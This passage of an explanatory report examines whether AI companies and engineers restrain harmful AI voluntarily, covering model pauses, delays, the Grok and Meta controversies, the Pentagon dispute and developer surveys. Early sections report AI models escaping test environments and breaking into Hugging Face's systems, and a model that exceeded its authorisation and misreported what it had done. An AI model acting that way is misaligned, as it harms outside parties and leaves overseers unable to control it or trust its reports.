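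In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped the isolated environment where the company was evaluating them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Withholding the models from the public did not protect Hugging Face. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and others also escaped internal tests that summer, and some of these models hacked into real systems while pursuing a goal.

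OpenAI responded by pausing both the training and the evaluation of its most capable models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the company concluded isolated environments alone could not contain such models. OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use that gives a model access to tools. It says the pause set it back against competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). That is plausible, since a company that stops training loses time even if it has nothing ready to sell. The pause applied to developing models as well as releasing them. But OpenAI stopped only after its models had harmed another company, so the pause is evidence that it will respond to an accident, while the argument from good engineers depends on developers stopping before one.

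Anthropic has said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and some employees at AI companies share this worry. In a passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting its use while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Restricting internal use is more demanding than withholding a product, because AI companies rely on their own models for much of their programming and research. It is also harder to check, because outsiders cannot see which model an engineer is using.

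Clear cases of developers declining to build a dangerous capability are rare. Moonshot's filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro comes close, but the company also had the unfiltered version it used for comparison, which was better at hacking.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, the company's frontier safety policy. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached it. Given the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical, and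 the rating meant that it needed stronger safeguards.

Four weeks later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), the company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October, and expected it to handle more complex tasks with less human help. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar."

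Jain's explanation concerned the model's behaviour. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reported that the model had done worse than the previous one on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and the other testing whether it accurately reported what it had done. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, added that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

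This makes it hard to judge how much holding the model back cost OpenAI. A company that gives an AI agent access to its files does not want one that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, so OpenAI had some commercial reason to hold the model back, as with LeCun's car brakes. But an agent that keeps working on a hard task is worth more to customers than one that gives up, and OpenAI withheld that improvement too. With the launch only weeks away, it had a good deal to lose by cancelling.

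Beaumont calls the decision a delay, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model. Both descriptions are fair, because OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra but released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Customers waited between two and seven weeks longer for a new Astra model than OpenAI had planned. If the successor behaves better, the decision reduced a danger to users and to anyone whose systems an agent might enter without permission. It did little to limit what a criminal could do with Astra's hacking ability, because OpenAI stopped the launch over a different problem.

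No law required OpenAI to cancel the model. But Beaumont notes that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when technology companies were under new pressure to answer for how people might abuse their models. The stronger safeguards that followed the Critical rating are also less voluntary than they would have been before California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

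OpenAI has since made its release requirements stricter, and says they are slowing its launches. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on November 18, sets out protections for each stage of a model's life. OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors their behaviour before and during internal use, and adds protections against misuse when it sells them. If OpenAI keeps to these requirements, that will be better evidence of restraint than one cancelled launch, because a standing requirement applies even when the next model is commercially important.

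### What Anthropic postponed

On November 30, 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described several steps that Anthropic had taken on its own. News reports ran some of them together. Johnson described the six-week delay as a pause in releasing Anthropic's latest model, although Amodei was writing about a model that the company had not yet begun to pretrain. The steps hold back different things:

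| Step | What Anthropic holds back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve |
| Internal limit | Full use of one finished model by its own staff | During further testing and work on monitoring |
| Pretraining delay | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Waiting period | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | 14 days, as an experiment |

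The release pause resembles the restriction on Mythos Preview. Anthropic delayed some launches after finding that its classifiers were not good enough for more capable models. Its existing models stay on sale, so the revenue it gives up is the extra that newer models would have brought. The pause has no fixed end. Anthropic sets the standard and decides when it has met it, so it could shorten the pause for commercial reasons without outsiders being able to tell.

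Only Anthropic's pretraining delay postpones building a model. The company wanted time to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident or concern had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). If so, it is a purer example of precaution than OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face incident. Amodei added that the delay could continue past January if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress. As of December 5, it is too early to know whether the delay will last as long as Anthropic promised.

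Amodei writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company joined the stock market on November 19, after raising $81 billion in the largest share offering on record, and that its shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened after it announced the delay. The rise makes it hard to describe the decision as a financial sacrifice, though it does not prove that the delay cost Anthropic nothing, since investors may have valued a reputation for caution or been reacting to something else that morning.

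Staff reassignments are stronger evidence. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. People with these skills are scarce and expensive, and while they do this work they are not making the next model more capable.

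One commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of their training anyway. In that case, Anthropic would have held nothing back. Another commenter replied that a false claim this public would probably provoke a whistleblower. That is some reason to think Anthropic was telling the truth, especially as it now has outside evaluators working inside the company, but a truthful announcement would still not show what Anthropic would have done without the pause.

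Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. At other times, he says, circumstances force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious. This seems right for the cases here. The company visibly gave something up with Mythos Preview and the staff transfers, but what it gave up with the pretraining delay is still uncertain.

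### Six weeks or three days

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If its rivals keep going, a company that delays six weeks loses half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of its lead over Chinese models. A commenter on LessWrong wrote that OpenAI had slowed by about the same amount that autumn because of its own safety problems. If so, Anthropic lost less than six weeks of ground to OpenAI.

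The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much later dangerous capabilities will arrive worldwide because of a 42-day delay in one company's training run. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the model of AI progress behind that estimate. The model tracks effective compute, the computing power that goes into AI, adjusted for improvements in method. If a new method gets the same result from half the computing power, effective compute doubles even with no new chips. The forecasters then estimate how much effective compute it will take to produce an Automated Coder, their term for an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for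 coding.

The forecasters prefer to estimate this from how much AI already speeds up programmers. They subtract one from the speed-up, work out how fast the remainder doubles, and extend the trend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast and that the remainder, 0.5, doubles every six months. The speed-up would reach 2 after six months, 3 after a year and 5 after eighteen months. Such a forecast depends heavily on the trend continuing. The forecasters say their earlier method, which relied on the length of the tasks AI could complete, had "huge weaknesses".

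The estimate for the six-week delay depends most on the assumption that research continues during it. Anthropic has postponed one training run, but its researchers can still use its existing AI models to write code, run experiments and look for better methods. When pretraining starts in January, it can use whatever they have found, which makes up for much of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the resulting delay. Even if the true figure were several times larger, it would be much shorter than six weeks.

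Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because a company may give up a good part of its lead while barely changing the date on which dangerous capabilities appear if the research that produces them continues. Lifland's figure is more relevant to the test of danger, though it leaves out what Anthropic may achieve in those weeks. If the company makes its weights much harder to steal, the delay will have reduced the danger even if the next model is just as capable as it would have been without the delay.

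The 14-day waiting period could matter more than the pretraining delay because it would recur, whereas the pretraining delay happens once. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that after training each model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow the cycle in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.

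Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to the waiting period throughout the phase when AI rapidly speeds up its own development, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and estimates a 37-day delay to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

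These figures depend on Anthropic keeping up the practice for as long as it matters, but so far it has promised only an experiment. Amodei thinks the law should require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one his company is trying. Lifland expects a wait of that length to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, generously assuming that it began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in a model.

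## How much of their restraint comes from outside pressure?

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview before outsiders knew what the model could do. In other cases, large companies left harmful features in place until someone outside objected.

### Grok's pictures

Elon Musk runs xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and owns the social network X. On December 29, 2025, X gave users a feature for altering real photographs with Grok, Newswav reported. The feature would remove people's clothes on request. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) described a flood of requests to undress women and children or put them in sexual poses. Musk at first joined in by reposting generated pictures of himself and others, including Bill Gates, in bikinis, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*.

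Grok posted its pictures publicly, so outsiders could count them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made in eleven days. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of the sample as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That share, 65 percent, implies about 3 million sexualised images in all, or 190 a minute. The nonprofit estimated that 23,000 of them showed children, a less precise figure because it rests on only about a hundred images in the sample. The New York Times separately estimated that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

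X limited the feature to paying users on January 9. British Prime Minister Keir Starmer called the situation disgusting and shameful, and Indonesia and Malaysia announced they would block Grok (Briefly, *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*, 2026). On January 14, X added technical restrictions on undressing people in photographs, but Grok's separate app reportedly still undressed them later that month (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*).

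X offered the capability for free for eleven days, charged for it for the next five, and then restricted it in one of the two places where people could use it. Charging probably reduced the number of pictures, but paying customers kept the feature. X added the technical restrictions only five days later, which suggests that it could have had them ready at launch. Some of the pictures were probably also illegal in many countries, so even the later restrictions are weak evidence of voluntary restraint.

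### Meta's rules for chatbots

Meta had written down what its chatbots were allowed to do, whereas Grok's owners might say they had failed to foresee what users would do. Reuters' *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with children* (August 14, 2025) described an internal document that set standards for Meta's AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. The document permitted chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, produce false medical information, and help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

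Fudzilla's *Meta's AI rules allowed bots to flirt with kids* (2025) reports that Meta's legal, policy and engineering teams and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, which ran to some 200 pages. This weakens the argument that knowledgeable engineers will rule out the worst uses if they think about them, because Meta had a procedure for considering such uses and its reviewers still approved the rules.

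Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed passages after Reuters asked about them earlier that month. Senator Edward Markey had already written to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the company's chatbots in September 2023. In a later letter, Markey's office complained that Meta had not changed the rules until Reuters exposed them.

The Decoder (2025) reported that after deleting the passages, Meta also stopped its chatbots from talking to teenagers about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance, and limited teenagers to chatbots meant for education and creativity. This blocked their access to characters such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl". A Meta spokesperson admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate and called the new measures "interim changes".

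Both companies acted within weeks of coming under pressure, so unwillingness had held them back more than technical difficulty. The pressure also depended on outsiders finding out what was happening. Anyone on X could see what Grok was doing, but Meta's rules became public only because a reporter obtained them. This kind of pressure works poorly on a dangerous capability inside a laboratory, where neither the public nor a reporter can easily see it.

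### Lawsuits, customers and reputation

A company may also restrict a model because it expects trouble later. This looks voluntary to outsiders because nobody has ordered the company to act yet.

The clearest such threat is a lawsuit. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that it then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September, and OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits.

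The eight states suing OpenAI want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). The suits came after Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026), so OpenAI has reason to take the demand for penalties seriously.

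OpenAI answered that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. In August, two months after Florida sued and two months before the other states did, it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls. Given the timing, OpenAI may have been responding to legal risk, but it could also have been working on the problem for a year. The courts have not yet decided whether the states' allegations are true.

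The states rely on consumer protection law. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, their central claim is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. Such a claim depends partly on what the company told its customers, so a developer might respond by making its product safer or simply by promising less. Lawsuits are also a weaker threat for the dangers that worry legislators most. Parents can see which chatbot their child was using, but a hospital hit by ransomware may never learn which model wrote it.

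Customers press for restraint when they themselves would suffer without it. But the people whom Grok's customers undressed in photographs were often not customers, so they couldn't put pressure on the company by cancelling a subscription and had to rely on governments and the press. Reputation can protect such people if the company cares what the public thinks, but Musk's first reaction was to repost the pictures.

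### The statements of September 2026

Within nine hours on September 12, the leaders of four competing AI companies endorsed slower development. Dario Amodei published an essay on pacing frontier models. Elon Musk then wrote that "Dario is right", OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction. Berkowitz (2026) suggested in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

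The timing supports this reading. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were asking the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was promoting a bill to pause development and outlaw the most advanced systems. The Associated Press also raised a possible financial motive in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), reporting that the companies were presenting themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed capital from the stock market. In the same article, Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk distracts from existing harms, such as military systems that kill people.

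Amodei asked for law, as he had in June, whereas a company that only wanted to avoid regulation would ask for time to regulate itself. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that by November 30 his proposals also included evaluators inside the companies and government power to block training. These rules would restrict Anthropic more than any American law now in force. But they would be much less strict than what Sanders wanted, so the proposals are also consistent with wanting a milder law in place before Congress passes one that Anthropic finds unacceptable.

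The companies' actions after September are more informative. President Trump called the talk of danger a "HOAX", so he was unlikely to sign a harsh federal law. On September 29 the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and after the midterms Congress had still passed nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI spoke out again on November 30 anyway, and Anthropic announced that it was delaying a training run. If they had spoken only to head off legislation, they could have stopped before then. They may have been thinking of the next Congress, but a ban looked no more likely than it had in September.

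Pressure from the stock market explains Anthropic's behaviour better than OpenAI's. Anthropic listed its shares in November, while Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. That will have disappointed some investors, though a company may also have financial reasons to put off a listing.

The September politics also cannot explain earlier decisions. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, and OpenAI paused training after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. The threat of legislation probably explains why four rivals said much the same thing on the same day, but it does not explain everything the companies did in 2026.

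### Do calls for regulation serve large firms?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, thinks the companies want regulation because it would help them. This is called *regulatory capture*, in which an industry steers the rules to protect the companies they were meant to control. In September he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture".

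Sacks's economic argument concerns fixed costs. An audit costs about the same for a large company as for a small one, and large laboratories can absorb it, "especially when their product is a single model family". Suppose, with invented numbers, that auditing each model costs $2 million. A laboratory with one model and $10 billion in revenue would pay 0.02 percent of that revenue. A firm that earns $30 million adapting twenty small models for business customers would owe $40 million and have to close. Sacks says that such rules do "not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses now use. The large companies would spend some money on compliance but face fewer competitors. They also know the most about testing models, so officials would probably borrow their methods when writing the rules, and their rivals would have to adopt those methods.

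The companies reply that they supported regulation before it served their current interests. Anthropic told the Associated Press that it has been calling for regulation for several years. Amodei's main argument is that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". A law would address Fauchet's objection that voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them, because it would impose the same costs on careful and careless companies. Legislators can also exempt small firms, as New York's RAISE Act does with its thresholds for computing and revenue. The firm with twenty small models would have no obligations under such a law.

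If only the largest models pose serious danger, exempting smaller ones addresses most of Sacks's objection. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially open-weight ones. A law must therefore either leave part of the danger unregulated or impose the costs Sacks describes.

Either way, his charge is about who would gain from a rule, and a rule that enriches Anthropic can still make an attack less likely. Legislators have good reason to be suspicious of the details and to ask small developers about them, but that doesn't mean they should do nothing.

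Sacks's dare was a fair test, and the results so far are mixed. Anthropic slowed down without being forced to, but only by six weeks, and Sacks repeated his charge the day it announced the slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI were also among the companies that could not commit to automatic holds on releases at October's New York City Council hearing. That is consistent with Amodei's view that no company can risk going first. It also means that a legislator who accepts his argument for a law has little reason to rely on voluntary restraint in the meantime.

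### When the pressure runs the other way

The US government is a customer too, and in 2026 it punished a developer for keeping limits on its product. Most of the facts below come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which treats them as largely undisputed.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave the public, allowing foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but it kept its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. These bans were contract clauses that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means, and it could not directly see what the military did with the model.

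In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. On February 24, 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree and said he would otherwise designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress had created with foreign saboteurs in mind. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a law for securing goods the country needs, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

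Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. More than a hundred business customers wrote to Anthropic with concerns. The company estimated that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

The Pentagon could get AI from other companies. A week earlier, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) had reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards for unclassified military use. On the evening of the deadline, Altman announced an agreement covering classified systems. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026), he said it reflected OpenAI's principles against domestic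 mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force. In a memo to his staff that later leaked, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". DefenseScoop (2026) reported that by May 1, eight companies had agreed to supply AI to classified networks "for lawful operational use".

Anthropic's refusal is therefore a very strong example of costly restraint that no law required, because the company kept its limits while the government was threatening it. The refusal has also lasted. Whether it reduced the danger is much less clear. If OpenAI's limits are as firm as Altman said, the refusal may have helped preserve two important restrictions across the industry. If they aren't, the Pentagon has bought from OpenAI what Anthropic refused to provide.

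The Pentagon's case is that an elected government, not a supplier, decides how the country fights, and that an army cannot plan around software whose maker may object during an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that a company is free to criticise the government and turn down its business, but that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. Officials also worried that Anthropic could train its views into the next version of Claude. These are reasonable grounds for buying from another supplier. Anthropic never disputed that, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch.

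Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had not given the company a proper chance to respond beforehand. The law in that case concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that Anthropic did not fit the definition. She noted that on the day the company received its formal notice, Pentagon officials were still writing to Amodei that a deal was "very close".

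On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one against Anthropic under a broader law from 2018. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that this law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its use, whatever the motive. The judges accepted that Anthropic's intentions were "noble" but said the question was what the company does, "not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deception, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to choose between agreeing to the secretary's demands and risking the same label.

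The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. They conflict over the government's reason. Lin found that the government was punishing speech, while the appeals court found that it had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. The appeals court's finding is more worrying for a developer considering similar limits. A company can avoid trouble over its public statements by keeping quiet, but if the government may exclude it for the refusal itself, it can avoid exclusion only by giving up the limit.

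On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20. That day, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the September ruling is the latest one and the designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

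### Which harms do developers curb unprompted?

The harms that developers have guarded against without much prompting are mostly large and dramatic. Anthropic withheld a model that could have broken into much of the world's software, and blocked nearly all biology questions when it launched Fable 5. These are the dangers that AI researchers discuss among themselves. A disaster of this kind would also be traced to a handful of companies and could ruin the one responsible. And the blocked feature is seldom what most customers came for.

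Developers have been slower to restrain features that users enjoy but that harm many people, one at a time. AI-generated images that undressed strangers brought activity to X. A chatbot that flatters or flirts keeps people talking to it, and the states allege the same about ChatGPT. The person harmed is often a child or someone who never used the product, and no single case is big enough to threaten the company.

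There are exceptions to this pattern. OpenAI kept Voice Engine from the public because of the risk of ordinary impersonation, and Anthropic accepted heavy losses over surveillance. The pattern may also partly reflect which companies are involved, since the two clearest failures come from xAI and Meta and most of the restraint comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. But OpenAI appears on both sides. If the states prove their allegations, it will have held back its most capable hacking models while selling a chatbot that harmed teenagers, a difference that would be hard to explain by the character of its engineers.

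News coverage also favors scandals over quiet corrections. Meta and xAI have presumably dropped other harmful features before anyone outside the companies heard of them, and nobody can count those.

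## Do individual programmers refuse harmful work, and does it change anything?

Engineers do not always stop harmful work when it reaches them. Meta's engineering team was among those that approved the chatbot rules Reuters exposed in 2025. Surveys and experiments can roughly measure how many engineers would be willing to try. Whether trying helps depends on how much power they have, because if one engineer refuses, another may do the work instead.

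### What developers say they would do

More than 100,000 programmers answered the annual survey that Stack Overflow (2018), a site where programmers help one another, ran that January. The company summed up the answers to its new questions on ethics as "a lot of ethical gray". According to Packt Hub, 58.5 percent said they would not write unethical code if asked, and 4.8 percent said they would. Nearly all the rest said it would depend on the code. Computer Weekly reported that when asked who bears the most responsibility for code that does something unethical, 57.5 percent chose upper management and just under 20 percent chose the programmer who wrote it. About four in five therefore thought the responsibility lay mainly with someone other than the programmer.

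Miklian and Hoelscher (2025), in *A New Digital Divide?*, asked a more specific question and got a very different answer. In mid-2024, they surveyed 421 software developers in and around Silicon Valley, most of them at companies with more than 1,000 employees. They asked what the developers would do if pressured to restrict people's freedoms, for example by creating a security feature that could be used to spy on citizens. Seventy-four percent said they would still build it. The other 26 percent said they would refuse or raise it with someone more senior, so fewer than 26 percent would flatly refuse.

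The wording probably explains much of the gap between the two surveys. Stack Overflow let each programmer decide what "unethical" meant, and people can easily promise not to do something they have already called wrong. Miklian and Hoelscher described a feature with a respectable purpose and a possible bad use, which is how engineers usually encounter dangerous work. Their sample was not random and the question was hypothetical, so the 74 percent is only a rough guide. But over half of the developers said they regretted the social impact of something they had worked on at their current company. Most thought their employers dealt with social harm only after it became public, which is what happened with Grok's pictures and Meta's chatbots.

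Neither survey was specifically about AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent survey of AI researchers, based on 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. Asked what one thing about AI worried them most, 10.6 percent named malicious use, the most common answer, and 9.9 percent named incorrect or inappropriate use. Only 3 percent named a threat to human existence. Tech Brew (2025) reported that in what was apparently the same survey, four in ten said AI should not be developed as fast as possible, while 29 percent said it should.

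Many AI researchers worry about the harms that restraint is supposed to prevent. But 77 percent of these respondents worked at universities or research organisations and would seldom have to decide whether to build a commercial product. O'Donovan and colleagues also asked about their worries, not about refusing work. *Shaping AI from within* (Selling and Strimling, 2026) reviews research on AI developers as a check on their own industry and finds the evidence limited and often contradictory.

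### Does a code of ethics change their decisions?

Programmers, like doctors and lawyers, have professional codes of ethics. The best known is from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether reading it changes ethical decisions.

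The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code, and then showed them the code. Everyone read 11 short scenarios, most of them based on real dilemmas that programmers had posted online, and chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

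Seeing the code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to what students or professionals chose in any scenario. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's cars ran software that cut emissions only during official tests. Of the 105 professionals, 42 chose to write software that would evade a test. The share was 43 percent among those who had seen the code of ethics and 38 percent among those who had not.

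With only about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. In a scenario about intellectual property, 71 percent of the professionals with the code chose one action, compared with 50 percent of those without it, and even that gap could have been due to chance. The comparison group had also heard an appeal to ethics, so the experiment tested what a written code adds to a general reminder. Still, it provides no evidence that a code stops engineers from building harmful software.

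News stories may influence programmers more than codes of ethics do. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them chose to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Knowing how the scandal ended may have deterred them, but students who follow such news may already be more careful.

McNamara and colleagues note that software engineers at Volkswagen raised objections with their managers but did not go to the authorities. The engineers didn't have the power to stop the company from selling the cars, and the extra pollution caused an estimated 59 early deaths in the United States.

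### What happens after an engineer objects

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers what happened when they had an ethical concern at work. They surveyed 115 people in 2022 and interviewed 21 of them. The most common concerns were military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). Because the researchers looked for people who had such concerns, the study can't show how common the concerns are, but it describes in detail what people did about them.

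One engineer raised problems on two jobs, and the response depended on whether fixing the problem served the company or meant defying a paying client. On the first job, he found a possible error in a safety simulation for construction cranes. His company welcomed the warning because there had been several widely reported crane accidents, and it investigated and found a mistake in the data. On the other job, a client wanted software that rounded off the locations of properties, which would have wrongly denied some people insurance. He proposed a third answer, "maybe", for properties near a boundary. The client told him that she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit.

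Objecting to a company's whole business is even harder. An engineer at a payday lender expected the founders to answer an ultimatum with "Alright, leave, I guess," so he never raised his concern.

Some of the engineers refused. They asked for other projects, worked slowly, did the job badly on purpose, threatened to resign, or left. One who worked on hospital software would not put patients at risk by rushing out an update. He told his manager to write him up or fire him, and management reconsidered. Another left a project meant to identify customers who were likely to take on more debt than they could afford. He was the only competent programmer on it, and he doubts that the client ever got it working. But when a contractor turned down work on ethical grounds, the company hired someone else. He wondered whether he should have taken the contract and done the work badly.

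Widder and colleagues also mention Palantir, a data analysis company. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, said that some of his favourite employees had left over its work for US immigration authorities, but the company kept the contract.

Refusal tended to work when the engineer was hard to replace or could appeal to something the company already wanted. One researcher steered a project from identifying strangers' faces to checking whether two pictures showed the same person. He told his managers that he was worried about bias and surveillance, but he argued for the change on the grounds that the team was too small for the original, harder task.

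Only one of the 21 interviewees worked for one of the largest technology companies at the time. Leading AI researchers are scarcer than ordinary programmers and probably have more influence. But *Who Governs the Builders?*, a University of Manchester study of AI engineers, also found that workplace culture kept people from acting on risks they knew about.

### Why refusing alone is difficult

Engineers can refuse harmful work only if they recognise it. Large projects divide the work so finely that many people never see how the product will be used. One engineer in Widder and colleagues' study was improving a telecommunications device when a manager mentioned its main customer, and he inferred that the device was probably for government surveillance.

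Harmful work is harder to recognize and refuse with AI models, because the same training often produces both useful and dangerous capabilities. As Kimi K3.1 Pro showed, a model that is good at programming already has most of the skills it needs for hacking. An engineer who improves a model's ability to read unfamiliar code also helps future attackers without being asked to. Pinker's advice not to build a "Doomsday Computer" is easy to follow only if engineers can tell that they are building one.

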